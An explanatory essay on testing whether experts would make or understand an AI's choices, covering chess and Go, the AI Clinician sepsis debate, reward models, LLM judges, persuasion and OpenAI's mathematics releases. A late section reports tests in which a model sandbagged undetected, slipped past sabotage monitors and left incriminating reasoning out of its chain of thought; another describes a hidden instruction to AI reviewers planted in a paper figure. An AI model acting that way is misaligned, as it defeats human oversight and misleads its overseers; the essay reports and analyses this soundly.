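The results are better evidence that some of AlphaZero's unusual plans can be learned than that the plans were new, since the grandmasters found a quarter of the moves before any teaching.

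### How professional Go changed

Schut and colleagues tested four people over a short period, whereas *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. Shin, Kim and colleagues used a superhuman program to simulate 58 billion patterns of play and compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice.

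Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that were new to the historical record, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues say only that the programs "may have" caused the improvement, since other things also changed in those years.

As background to its own research on elite chess players, *Computers and chess masters* summarises two further studies that strengthen the case. One found that the quality of Go decisions was fairly stable until a free program of the new type came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The other study found that players with access to the programs improved significantly, while players in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. The soldiers may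 also have had less time for Go, so access to the programs may not explain the whole difference.

It is harder to know what the players learned. A program scored their moves, so a professional who memorised openings the program rates highly would score better without understanding them. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, agreement between people's moves and those of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor had been rising over 300 years of recorded games, and has risen steeply since 2017. Copying could explain much of the recent rise. To separate copying from understanding, researchers could take openings that players have learned from programs, change a detail so that the usual move becomes bad, and see whether players notice.

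Whatever the reason, the probability that human experts would play some moves has changed over time, as KataGo's predictions show for the early corner invasion. A low probability describes a group of experts at a particular time, and it can change when they see the model's choice.

### Rarely chosen does not mean impossible to understand

Researchers can test whether experts would make the same choice as a model just by asking them to choose before they know what the model did. Testing whether experts can understand the model's choice requires a serious attempt to teach them. Grandmaster 1 found none of AlphaZero's moves at the start and five of 12 after studying, so the initial choices did not show what the grandmaster could learn.

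Experts can also understand a model's plan to different degrees. They may be able to follow it when they see it, predict the model's choice in a new position, or explain when the plan would fail. One grandmaster described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot", which suggests that the grandmaster could appreciate it but might not find the next one. More than half of the new puzzles remained unsolved after the teaching.

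Humans might still be able to understand a strategy that the grandmasters failed to learn. The grandmasters had limited time and only a few examples of each concept. They also could not play their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would reply, and Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this as an improvement. With better teaching, the grandmasters might have improved on the five concepts where their scores stayed level or fell.

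## Comparing treatment recommendations with clinicians' decisions

Unusual choices are harder to evaluate in medicine than in Go, even though hospitals have recorded huge numbers of expert decisions. Researchers can test an unusual Go move by having strong players finish many games from the same position, but doctors cannot return a patient to the same condition and try a different treatment. A hospital record includes what happened after the treatment the patient received, but not what would have happened with another.

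The best-known attempt concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive care doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), but they disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a program called the AI Clinician to recommend doses.

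### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

The researchers used records of 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour periods and described each period with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped periods with similar measurements into 750 patient states.

Each drug had five possible dose levels, one for no dose and four that each covered a quarter of the non-zero doses in the records, which made 25 combinations. For every state and combination, the researchers counted how often patients moved to each of the other states. The program gained 100 points if a patient survived for 90 days and lost 100 points if the patient died. It started with a random policy (a rule that assigns a combination to every state), then repeatedly estimated the policy's value and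 improved the policy until the policy stopped changing.

Clinicians' decisions also limited what the program could recommend, because the researchers left out transitions with fewer than five examples. They then compared its recommendations with what clinicians had done in 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units.

Patients received very nearly the AI Clinician's recommended dose of vasopressor 58% of the time and of fluid 36% of the time. A program that never recommended vasopressors would have matched clinicians on them more often, 83% of the time, because these patients were on vasopressors only 17% of the time. The AI Clinician would have given vasopressors 30% of the time.

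In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a later reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) came close to reporting the probability that a clinician would choose each recommendation. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended combination. They present this as evidence that the program avoids rare choices. But 5% is only slightly more than the 4% that each of the 25 combinations would get if clinicians picked at random, and in the other 237 states, no more than 5% had chosen the recommended one.

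### Why matching doses went with lower mortality

Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's advice, and it rose as the difference between the given and recommended doses grew. Imperial College London's press article *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that patients were less likely to survive when the doctor's decision differed from the program's. The same pattern can appear when the advice is harmful, so it doesn't establish that following the advice saves lives.

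Suppose a program recommends a low dose for everyone. Doctors give the low dose to 800 mildly ill patients, of whom 5% die, and a high dose to 200 severely ill patients, of whom 40% die. Mortality is 5% where doctors matched the program and 40% where they did not. Suppose also that 60% of the severely ill would have died on the low dose. Giving everyone the low dose, as the program recommends, would then have caused 40 more deaths. The comparison is misleading because severity of illness affects both the dose and the outcome, a problem known as confounding.

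Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, a group that included three of the AI Clinician's creators, found this problem in real data in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They trained a policy similar to the AI Clinician's on the same Boston database and plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. The graph was U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the gap was zero. They drew the same graph for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Those graphs were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable.

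How the researchers divided up the doses helps to explain this. Most doses were small and a few were very large, so the typical dose in three of the four non-zero ranges was close to zero on the scale of the graph. Unless a policy recommended the top range, its advice looked much like no treatment, and the graph mainly showed that patients on large doses were more likely to die. The published AI Clinician, which Gottesman and colleagues did not test, divided doses in the same way.

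The published graphs also averaged the differences between each patient's actual and recommended doses over time. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less would count as a perfect match.

### The support problem

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. It works only if the records include enough cases in which clinicians did what the new policy recommends, a condition called support. Support falls quickly when treatment involves a series of decisions. If clinicians take the recommended action half the time at each of five steps, and the steps are independent, about 3% of patients (0.5⁵) receive the whole recommended treatment.

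| Clinicians who take the recommended action at each step | Patients in 10,000 who followed all 5 steps | Patients in 10,000 who followed all 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,905 | 2,542 |
| 50% | 313 | 1 |
| 20% | 3 | Practically none |
| 5% | Practically none | Practically none |

If clinicians' decisions had a 5% chance of matching the recommended treatment at each step, a researcher would need 3.2 million patients to expect one whose treatment followed a five-step plan. The average stay in the data that Gottesman and colleagues used was longer, at thirteen four-hour steps.

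The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles the new policy. A patient's weight is the product, over all steps, of

probability that the new policy takes the action / probability that clinicians take it

If the new policy always takes the recommended action and clinicians take it half the time, each matching step doubles a patient's weight. After five matching steps the weight is 32, so the 313 patients whose treatment matched at every step represent about 10,000. Patients whose treatment differed from the recommendations even once have a weight of zero. The estimate therefore depends on a small share of the patients, who may be unusual.

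When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated their policy on 3,855 patients, on average only 25 had a weight above zero, and they stayed for 3.7 periods instead of 13. If 20% of 25 patients die, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points, which is too wide to tell a good policy from a bad one. Even a policy that always made the clinicians' most common choice had only 167 usable patients, because few patients receive the most common treatment at every step.

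To use more of the data, the AI Clinician's creators evaluated a softened policy that followed the program's advice 99% of the time and took other actions 1% of the time. This gave every patient some weight, but patients whose clinicians departed from the advice still counted for very little. Suppose clinicians choose the recommended combination 50% of the time and a particular alternative 10% of the time. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 combinations, choosing that alternative once instead of the recommended combination makes a patient's weight about 475 times smaller.

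By this method, clinicians' treatment had an estimated value of 56.9 points in the 128 units, and the AI Clinician's policy had 84.5. These values correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%, or slightly lower after allowing for a discount on later outcomes. For the gap to be real, better dosing of two existing treatments would have to prevent nearly two-thirds of deaths. That seems too good to be true, especially since, according to the 2018 paper, new treatments developed over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce deaths from sepsis.

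Another option is to simulate patients, using the table of transitions between states. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million courses of illness and got a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. But the simulated patients received the treatments that clinicians usually gave, so the match isn't evidence that the simulator is accurate for unusual treatments. When Gottesman and colleagues used a model of this kind to evaluate their own policy, they got an estimated value of about 70, even though a value of 50 on their scale would already have meant that nobody died.

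Ranking recommendations by how likely clinicians are to choose them therefore also roughly ranks them by how much evidence the records contain about them. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) conclude that learning from such records will be most reliable for refining existing practice. A treatment that clinicians would almost never choose, like AlphaGo's move 37 in Go, might save lives, but hospital records would contain little evidence of whether it did.

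### Criticisms and replies

*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) is the main published critique of the AI Clinician. The AI Clinician's creators built 500 models before choosing one. Jeter and colleagues noticed that in most of these models, a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than clinicians' treatment. It is hard to believe that patients with sepsis would do better untreated.

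Komorowski and colleagues replied that importance sampling scores the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. The first point is convincing, but it also means that the method can give a bad policy a high score by changing which patients count. The second rules out only the most extreme version of this problem, because the 25 short-stay patients in the earlier test suggest that a policy that recommends drugs can also be scored on an unrepresentative group.

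Jeter and colleagues also argued that the evaluation ignored difficult cases in which the program disagreed with clinicians and the patient died. Komorowski and colleagues answered that when the program and clinicians disagree, little can be inferred about which was right. This is a fair defence against the charge of bias towards the program, but it leaves the program's most distinctive advice untested.

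Another dispute was about the four-hour periods. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and recover within one period. The summary of that period might then show normal blood pressure and a dose of vasopressor, and a program could learn from this to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours is coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. Jeter and colleagues also wanted the program to earn points for restoring blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues had a stronger reply to this, because trials have found that improving such short-term measures can worsen survival.

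Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the program and showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is weak evidence about the original program because they showed only that case, and they used one-hour periods and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs.

More worryingly, Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment had almost no record of failure and the algorithm favoured it. The AI Clinician's minimum of five examples offers only a little protection. If half the patients in some state normally die, five in a row will survive about 3% of the time, and with 750 states and 25 combinations in each, this could happen by chance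 in many places.

The second result was that the policy's recommendations depended on the random starting point used to group patients. When the researchers sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different starting points, the new policies chose the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. These were deliberately simple models, but the test is worth repeating on any system before comparing it with clinicians. There is little point in asking why a recommendation differs from theirs if another training run would have produced a different one.

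Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready to treat patients. Its creators had called for clinical trials in the original paper.

### Panels and difficult patients

A panel of experts can judge treatments that no patient in the records received. In a blinded review, the experts see each case as it stood when the decision was made, with the clinician's choice and the model's unlabelled and in random order. They should not know whether the patient survived, since that could influence their judgement.

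Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, combined a panel with a comparison by patient subgroup. Their model compares a patient with similar past patients, estimates the risk of death under 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment, and recommends the combination with the lowest estimated risk. In 6,928 patients it had not been trained on, the model matched clinicians on 67.6% of fluid decisions and 90.5% of vasopressor decisions. The estimated value of its recommendations was 2.97 points higher than that of the clinicians' decisions (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61).

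The advantage disappeared in some groups of difficult patients. The model scored 1.43 points below clinicians where the reasonable treatments varied widely, and 2.98 points below where several organ systems had abnormal measurements. Both intervals included zero, so the model may not have been worse than clinicians in these groups, but it did significantly worse than with other patients. Severity alone did not remove the advantage, which was an estimated 2.37 points in the most severely ill patients, close to the overall figure.

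Agreement rates also need to be broken down by case complexity. A system that matches clinicians in 90% of 900 routine cases and 20% of 100 complex ones has an overall agreement rate of 83%, which hides its frequent disagreement with them in the cases where doctors most need help.

Sivaraman and colleagues then wrote six complex cases and had five sepsis experts agree on a quality score for every possible treatment. In late 2025, 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments for these cases, and each received AI advice on all but one of their cases. Because the experts had finished scoring before recruitment began, the physicians' choices could not influence the scores.

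| Type of advice | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The model's recommendations were worse, by the panel's standard, than the choices physicians made alone. Physicians who saw a single recommendation still did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did better than physicians without advice, but that difference could be due to chance. When the recommendation was poor, they often seemed to adjust it by choosing a treatment one step away on the grid of doses.

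Only 8.0% of the treatments physicians chose without advice matched what the model would have recommended. Each case had 14 to 16 options, so random picks would have matched almost as often. Yet the panel considered about a third of the model's recommendations optimal. When physicians saw the recommendation, the share choosing it rose to 26.8%. Decisions that a model has not influenced will therefore become harder to find once hospitals use such systems.

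Experts can share mistakes, so a panel's opinion is still no substitute for outcome data. Panels may be better at recognising danger than at choosing the best treatment. In the simulation study *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors who tried out six typical sepsis cases agreed with 93% of the researchers' labels of AI advice as safe or unsafe. In the complex cases, physicians without advice chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case. The cases differed in difficulty, but it makes sense that doctors can agree on which treatments are unsafe and still disagree on which is best.

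### Testing recommendations on new patients

Only a prospective study, which follows new patients as doctors treat them, can measure what happens when doctors receive the advice. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends starting with a silent trial, in which the system runs but does not affect care, then moving to limited use and finally a controlled study. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, most of the evidence on AI for managing fluids in sepsis is still retrospective.

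The AI Clinician's creators planned early-stage studies. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is a protocol for passive evaluation in working intensive care units. For a second study, in two London hospital trusts, MedPath lists three questions for clinicians: whether the suggested dose seems appropriate, too high or too low; whether they will change their prescription because of it; and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically. The last question is especially useful because it separates doses that seem dangerous from those a doctor merely would not have chosen.

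A randomised trial is the strongest test, but one that covers all patients could easily fail to detect the benefit of unusual advice. Suppose a system gives unusual advice for 5% of patients and, when doctors follow it, mortality among those patients falls from 30% to 20%. Mortality across all patients then falls by only half a percentage point. If overall mortality is about 20%, a trial would need roughly 100,000 patients in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

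If researchers instead randomised only the patients for whom the advice was unusual, they would need about 290 in each group, but they would have to screen about 11,600 patients to find them. Such a trial would be ethical only where doctors considered both treatments defensible, so the most surprising recommendations might never qualify for one.

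## Comparing language-model answers with expert ratings

The AI Clinician had 25 combinations of doses to choose from. A language model that answers a question in a paragraph could produce more paragraphs than anyone could list, and two experts will almost never write the same one. The probability that an expert would write any particular paragraph is therefore close to zero, even if every expert would agree with it. Researchers avoid this problem by having experts compare a few answers instead of estimating how likely experts would be to write each one.

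Experts rating a model's answers can prefer one they would never have written, just as Fan Hui came to prefer a Go move he hadn't played. Their ratings therefore rank answers more by how good experts think they are than by how likely a human is to give them.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Building and checking one takes five steps:

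1. Draw several answers to each question from the model under test, with enough randomness that they differ. Answers written by experts make a useful addition.
2. Show experts two answers to the same question, in random order and in the same format, with nothing to identify the writer. Each expert picks the better one. Several experts judge each pair, and some pairs come up twice.
3. Train the reward model to give each answer a score, r, so that the answers experts preferred score higher.
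4. Score new answers and sort them.
5. Check the ranking against experts whose judgements were not in the training data, using new questions.

The scores give the probability that an expert prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This method uses the Bradley–Terry model, with a neural network calculating each answer's strength. If three answers score 2.0, 1.2 and −0.5, experts should prefer the first to the second 69% of the time and the first to the third 92% of the time.

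Only differences between scores matter, and experts compare only answers to the same question. If the reward model added 10 points to the score of every answer about tax law, its predictions would not change. So if an answer about tax law scores higher than one about divorce, that is no evidence that the tax answer is better.

The final check needs new experts as well as new questions, because a reward model may have learned the personal tastes of the experts whose ratings it was trained on. How much experts agree with each other also limits how well any reward model can do on this check.

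### Predicting new raters

Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, reports a large test of such predictions in *The State of HUMAINE*, though with members of the public instead of experts. In data collected up to June 2026, 23,707 people in the UK and US talked to two unnamed language models about whatever they liked and then compared them. The company's predictors scored the conversations for qualities such as length, hedging and flattery, and picked the preferred model about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was the same for raters left out of training, so the predictors had not just learned individual tastes.

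Prolific tried several ways to improve on 66% accuracy. Having a language model read both conversations and predict the winner changed accuracy by only about a point, even when the model also had the rater's past reasoning. The researchers also had a language model explain choices that people had already made, then turned its explanations into new qualities to score, such as whether an answer named its sources. The explanations sounded convincing, but when the researchers scored these qualities without knowing who had won, the predictions got 1.4 points worse.

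Nobody knows how close 66% is to the agreement ceiling. People judged only their own conversations, so nobody else voted on the same pair, and Prolific has not yet asked anyone to repeat a comparison. The company notes that a single factor accounts for 65% of the variation in people's ratings, and thinks the match with 66% is probably not a coincidence. It may well be a coincidence, because the two percentages have different baselines, 0% for a share of variation and 50% for the accuracy of guessing between two options.

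The votes also measure what people like, which can differ from what is correct. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored highly for helpfulness and completeness but finished in the bottom half of the preference ranking.

### Replacing a human rater with a model

Experts are expensive, so researchers often have a language model rate answers in their place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a way to decide when this is justified. (An annotator is anyone who labels or rates items.) Their test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items:

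1. Leave out one rater and treat the other raters' judgements as the standard.
2. For each item, see whether the AI rater or the left-out person is closer to that standard.
3. Calculate ρ_AI, the share of items on which the AI rater is at least as close as the person, and ρ_person, the share on which the person is at least as close as the AI rater. Ties count towards both.
4. The AI rater beats that person if ρ_AI is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε.
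5. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The AI rater passes if it beats at least half of them.

The number ε is an allowance for the cost of using people. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. The statistic for each person is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is ρ_person − ρ_AI, s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, and n is the number of items.

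Suppose that on 100 answers the AI rater is closer to the standard 15 times, an expert is closer 20 times, and they tie 65 times. Then ρ_AI is 0.80, ρ_person is 0.85, d is 0.05 and s is about 0.59. With ε at 0.2, t is −2.5, which is below the threshold of about −1.7 for a single test, so the AI rater beats the expert. With ε at 0.1, t is only −0.8, so the AI rater does not beat the expert.

In this example the AI rater did slightly worse than the expert and still won. An AI rater that passes is an acceptable substitute given the savings, but it may not be as good as an expert. The allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most, though bad ratings often do the most harm in expert work.

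Calderon and colleagues tested six models of the GPT-4o generation on ten sets of ratings. An AI rater's winning rate is the share of people it beat. The table gives the best winning rate on seven of the sets when the prompt contained no example ratings.

| What people rated | Raters | ε | Best winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two chatbot conversations is better (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 |
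| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 |
| Emotional support for young people | 4 experts | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Features of skin lesions in photographs | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| How climate articles frame their subject | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Opinions in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The AI raters had the most trouble replacing experts, even with the larger allowance. Two models passed on the summaries once the prompt included four example ratings, and with the best prompts at least one model passed on every one of the ten sets except MT-Bench. Of the ten, MT-Bench is the closest to the comparisons a reward model learns from. Its experts agreed with one another on only 66% of judgements and compared only 120 pairs, and both facts make the test harder to pass.

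A model can also pass overall but fail on particular qualities. With the skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour, but they struggled with shape, including judging whether a lesion was asymmetrical or had an irregular border.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed the need for the same people to rate every item. They repeatedly draw a sample of items with at least three human ratings each, replace one rating per item with the AI's, and measure how much agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth, so if people's agreement is 0.60 (a disagreement of 0.40), agreement with the AI included must stay above 0.56. They recommend the test only where people's agreement is at least 0.2.

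In a test of 18 models on 20 sets of ratings, the AI rater passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). The pass rate rose to 47% when each model used its best prompting method, although picking the best of several methods makes a lucky pass more likely.

Both tests favour AI raters that follow the majority. Calderon and colleagues proved that when raters sort items into categories, an AI rater that always gave the majority's answer would have a perfect ρ_AI. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that an AI rater can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group, and suggest testing each group separately. That seems essential when experts belong to different schools of thought, like the psychiatrists who disagreed about what makes a reply safe, but each school then needs at least three raters.

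### Length, flattery and persuasion

Raters may prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality, and a reward model will learn those reasons too. Prolific measured some of them with odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. Each ratio compares an answer with one that scores one standard deviation lower on a given trait. The ratio for flattery was 1.33 across all comparisons and 1.12 after adjusting for each model's strength. At 1.12, the more flattering answer would win 53% of otherwise even comparisons. The ratio for achieving the user's goal was 1.28, which corresponds to 56%. Longer answers had no advantage (0.96).

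These figures need independent confirmation. Prolific sells access to panels of raters, so it benefits from the finding that people mostly reward substance. A language model scored the flattery, and the raters were not experts. The company attributes the gap between 1.33 and 1.12 to weak models flattering more, but that would lower the overall figure rather than raise it, so the explanation seems wrong.

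*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on a related problem. People rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters. After the debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them, the gap was still 4.1 points. It disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, with about 50 words per message instead of nearly 300.

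The AI's main advantage appears to have been how many factual claims it could make. It made about 37 per conversation, or 12 when the researchers limited it. Accuracy mattered much less, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Prolific's finding that length doesn't help. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, and Prolific's raters liked thorough answers but disliked padding. An answer full of plausible claims could do well in both studies, whether or not the claims were true.

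In the persuasion study, the experts did the persuading, and the people they tried to persuade were online survey participants, not specialists assessing work in their own field. Knowledge seemed to help a little, since the AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But even an informed member of the public usually can't check a claim about immigration in the middle of a conversation, whereas a physicist can check an equation. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI could talk experts into approving bad work, but it is still a good reason to limit the length of answers, give experts time to check claims, and keep them from discussing an answer with its author before they rate it.

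The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Asking experts to rate some answers again weeks later might show whether persuasion influenced their first ratings.

Researchers can measure a bias in expert ratings directly by editing answers. Suppose they take 200 answers, make a copy of each that differs only by an opening compliment, and ask experts which version is better. If experts choose the flattering version 120 times, or 60%, the 95% interval is 53 to 67%, which is good evidence of a bias. The same method works for length, but the extra text must add no information, because added information can make the longer answer better.

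Unlike people, AI raters are vulnerable to hidden instructions. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. Human reviewers would probably miss it, but a language model might read and follow it. The publisher has retracted the paper.

### Mathematics that outruns its reviewers

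Expert ratings are useful only if experts can judge the work. In February 2026, a test called First Proof made that easier by using problems whose solutions the setters already knew. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the 11-person team chose ten lemmas (small results on the way to a larger theorem) from papers they had written but not released. AI companies had a week to prove them. Five of OpenAI's proofs appeared correct, but OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness was still hard to establish without expert review.

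On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, far more than experts could review and largely the work of an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. A mathematician who took a week over each manuscript would need about 14 years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a computer-checked formal proof.

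Some of the writing was unreadable even to experts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read a manuscript on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. But another mathematician, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), thought the papers he had seen were better at citing other people's work.

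A ranking by expert preference could easily put a correct but unreadable proof below a clear one with a fatal error. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that counts only the problems found in one day. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.

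International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the manuscripts whose results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to also list the problems its model failed to solve. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell how reliable the model is on a new problem.

Auditing a random sample would be more informative than letting experts pick the manuscripts that interest them. If reviewers checked 60 manuscripts chosen at random and found serious errors in six, the rate of serious errors would probably be between 4% and 20%. That range is wide, but it would apply to the whole release.

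#### What formal proof checking adds

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This check does not depend on what experts like or on the model's own confidence, and no such test of correctness was available for sepsis treatments. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have a Lean version, so reviewers could spend most of their time on the rest.

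Lean checks only the formal statement it receives. If a manuscript claims a result for all whole numbers but the Lean version covers only primes, Lean will accept a valid proof about primes, and a person still has to notice the mismatch.

In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the computer-checked Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result may be correct, but an expert studying the paper would see a different argument from the one the computer checked.

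A formal check also does not show whether a result is new or important. After OpenAI released ten other results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The check does not make a proof easier to understand either, because Lean versions are long and "often pedantic" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

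Experts cannot rate work they are not allowed to see. In late October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory in physics. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### Written reasoning as evidence

If experts cannot follow an answer, they might learn more from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. For the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI published only abridged summaries of the reasoning, and only for ten of the 372 groups of results. Even a complete chain of thought would be partial evidence, because a model can write down a convincing reason that did not affect its answer and leave out one that did.

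OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer reading its chain of thought is less able to detect what it is doing. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

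These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they are not evidence that Astra hides its reasons when it answers an ordinary question. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text. The company also says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. But if a model can leave incriminating reasons out of its chain of thought, their absence is weak evidence that they didn't affect what it did. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

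Later models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which can pass calculations through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

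A model's written reasoning is most useful as a source of hypotheses to test. Suppose a model recommends drug A over drug B and writes that the patient's kidneys are too weak for B. A researcher can ask again with only the kidney results changed to normal. If the model switches to B in 80 of 100 such cases, kidney function clearly affects its choice. If it switches in only three, the stated reason probably had little to do with the recommendation, even if experts found it sensible.

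## What the ranking cannot explain

The ranking compares only choices, so it cannot explain why the model made them. Suppose that 90% of kidney specialists would also have chosen drug A for the patient with weak kidneys, because they consider drug B dangerous for such patients. The human probability would be 90%, and the model's choice would rank near the top, whether the model chose drug A for the specialists' reason or because its name comes first in the alphabet.

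### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which describe what produced the model's choice. People often confuse the two. The specialists' reason is plausible, but whether it is faithful depends on how the model made its choice.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge will rely on it in a decision with legal consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against asking people to rate faithfulness. Anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by reading it would already understand the model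 and wouldn't need the explanation. A panel of specialists can therefore judge whether a reason is medically sound, but not whether the model used it.

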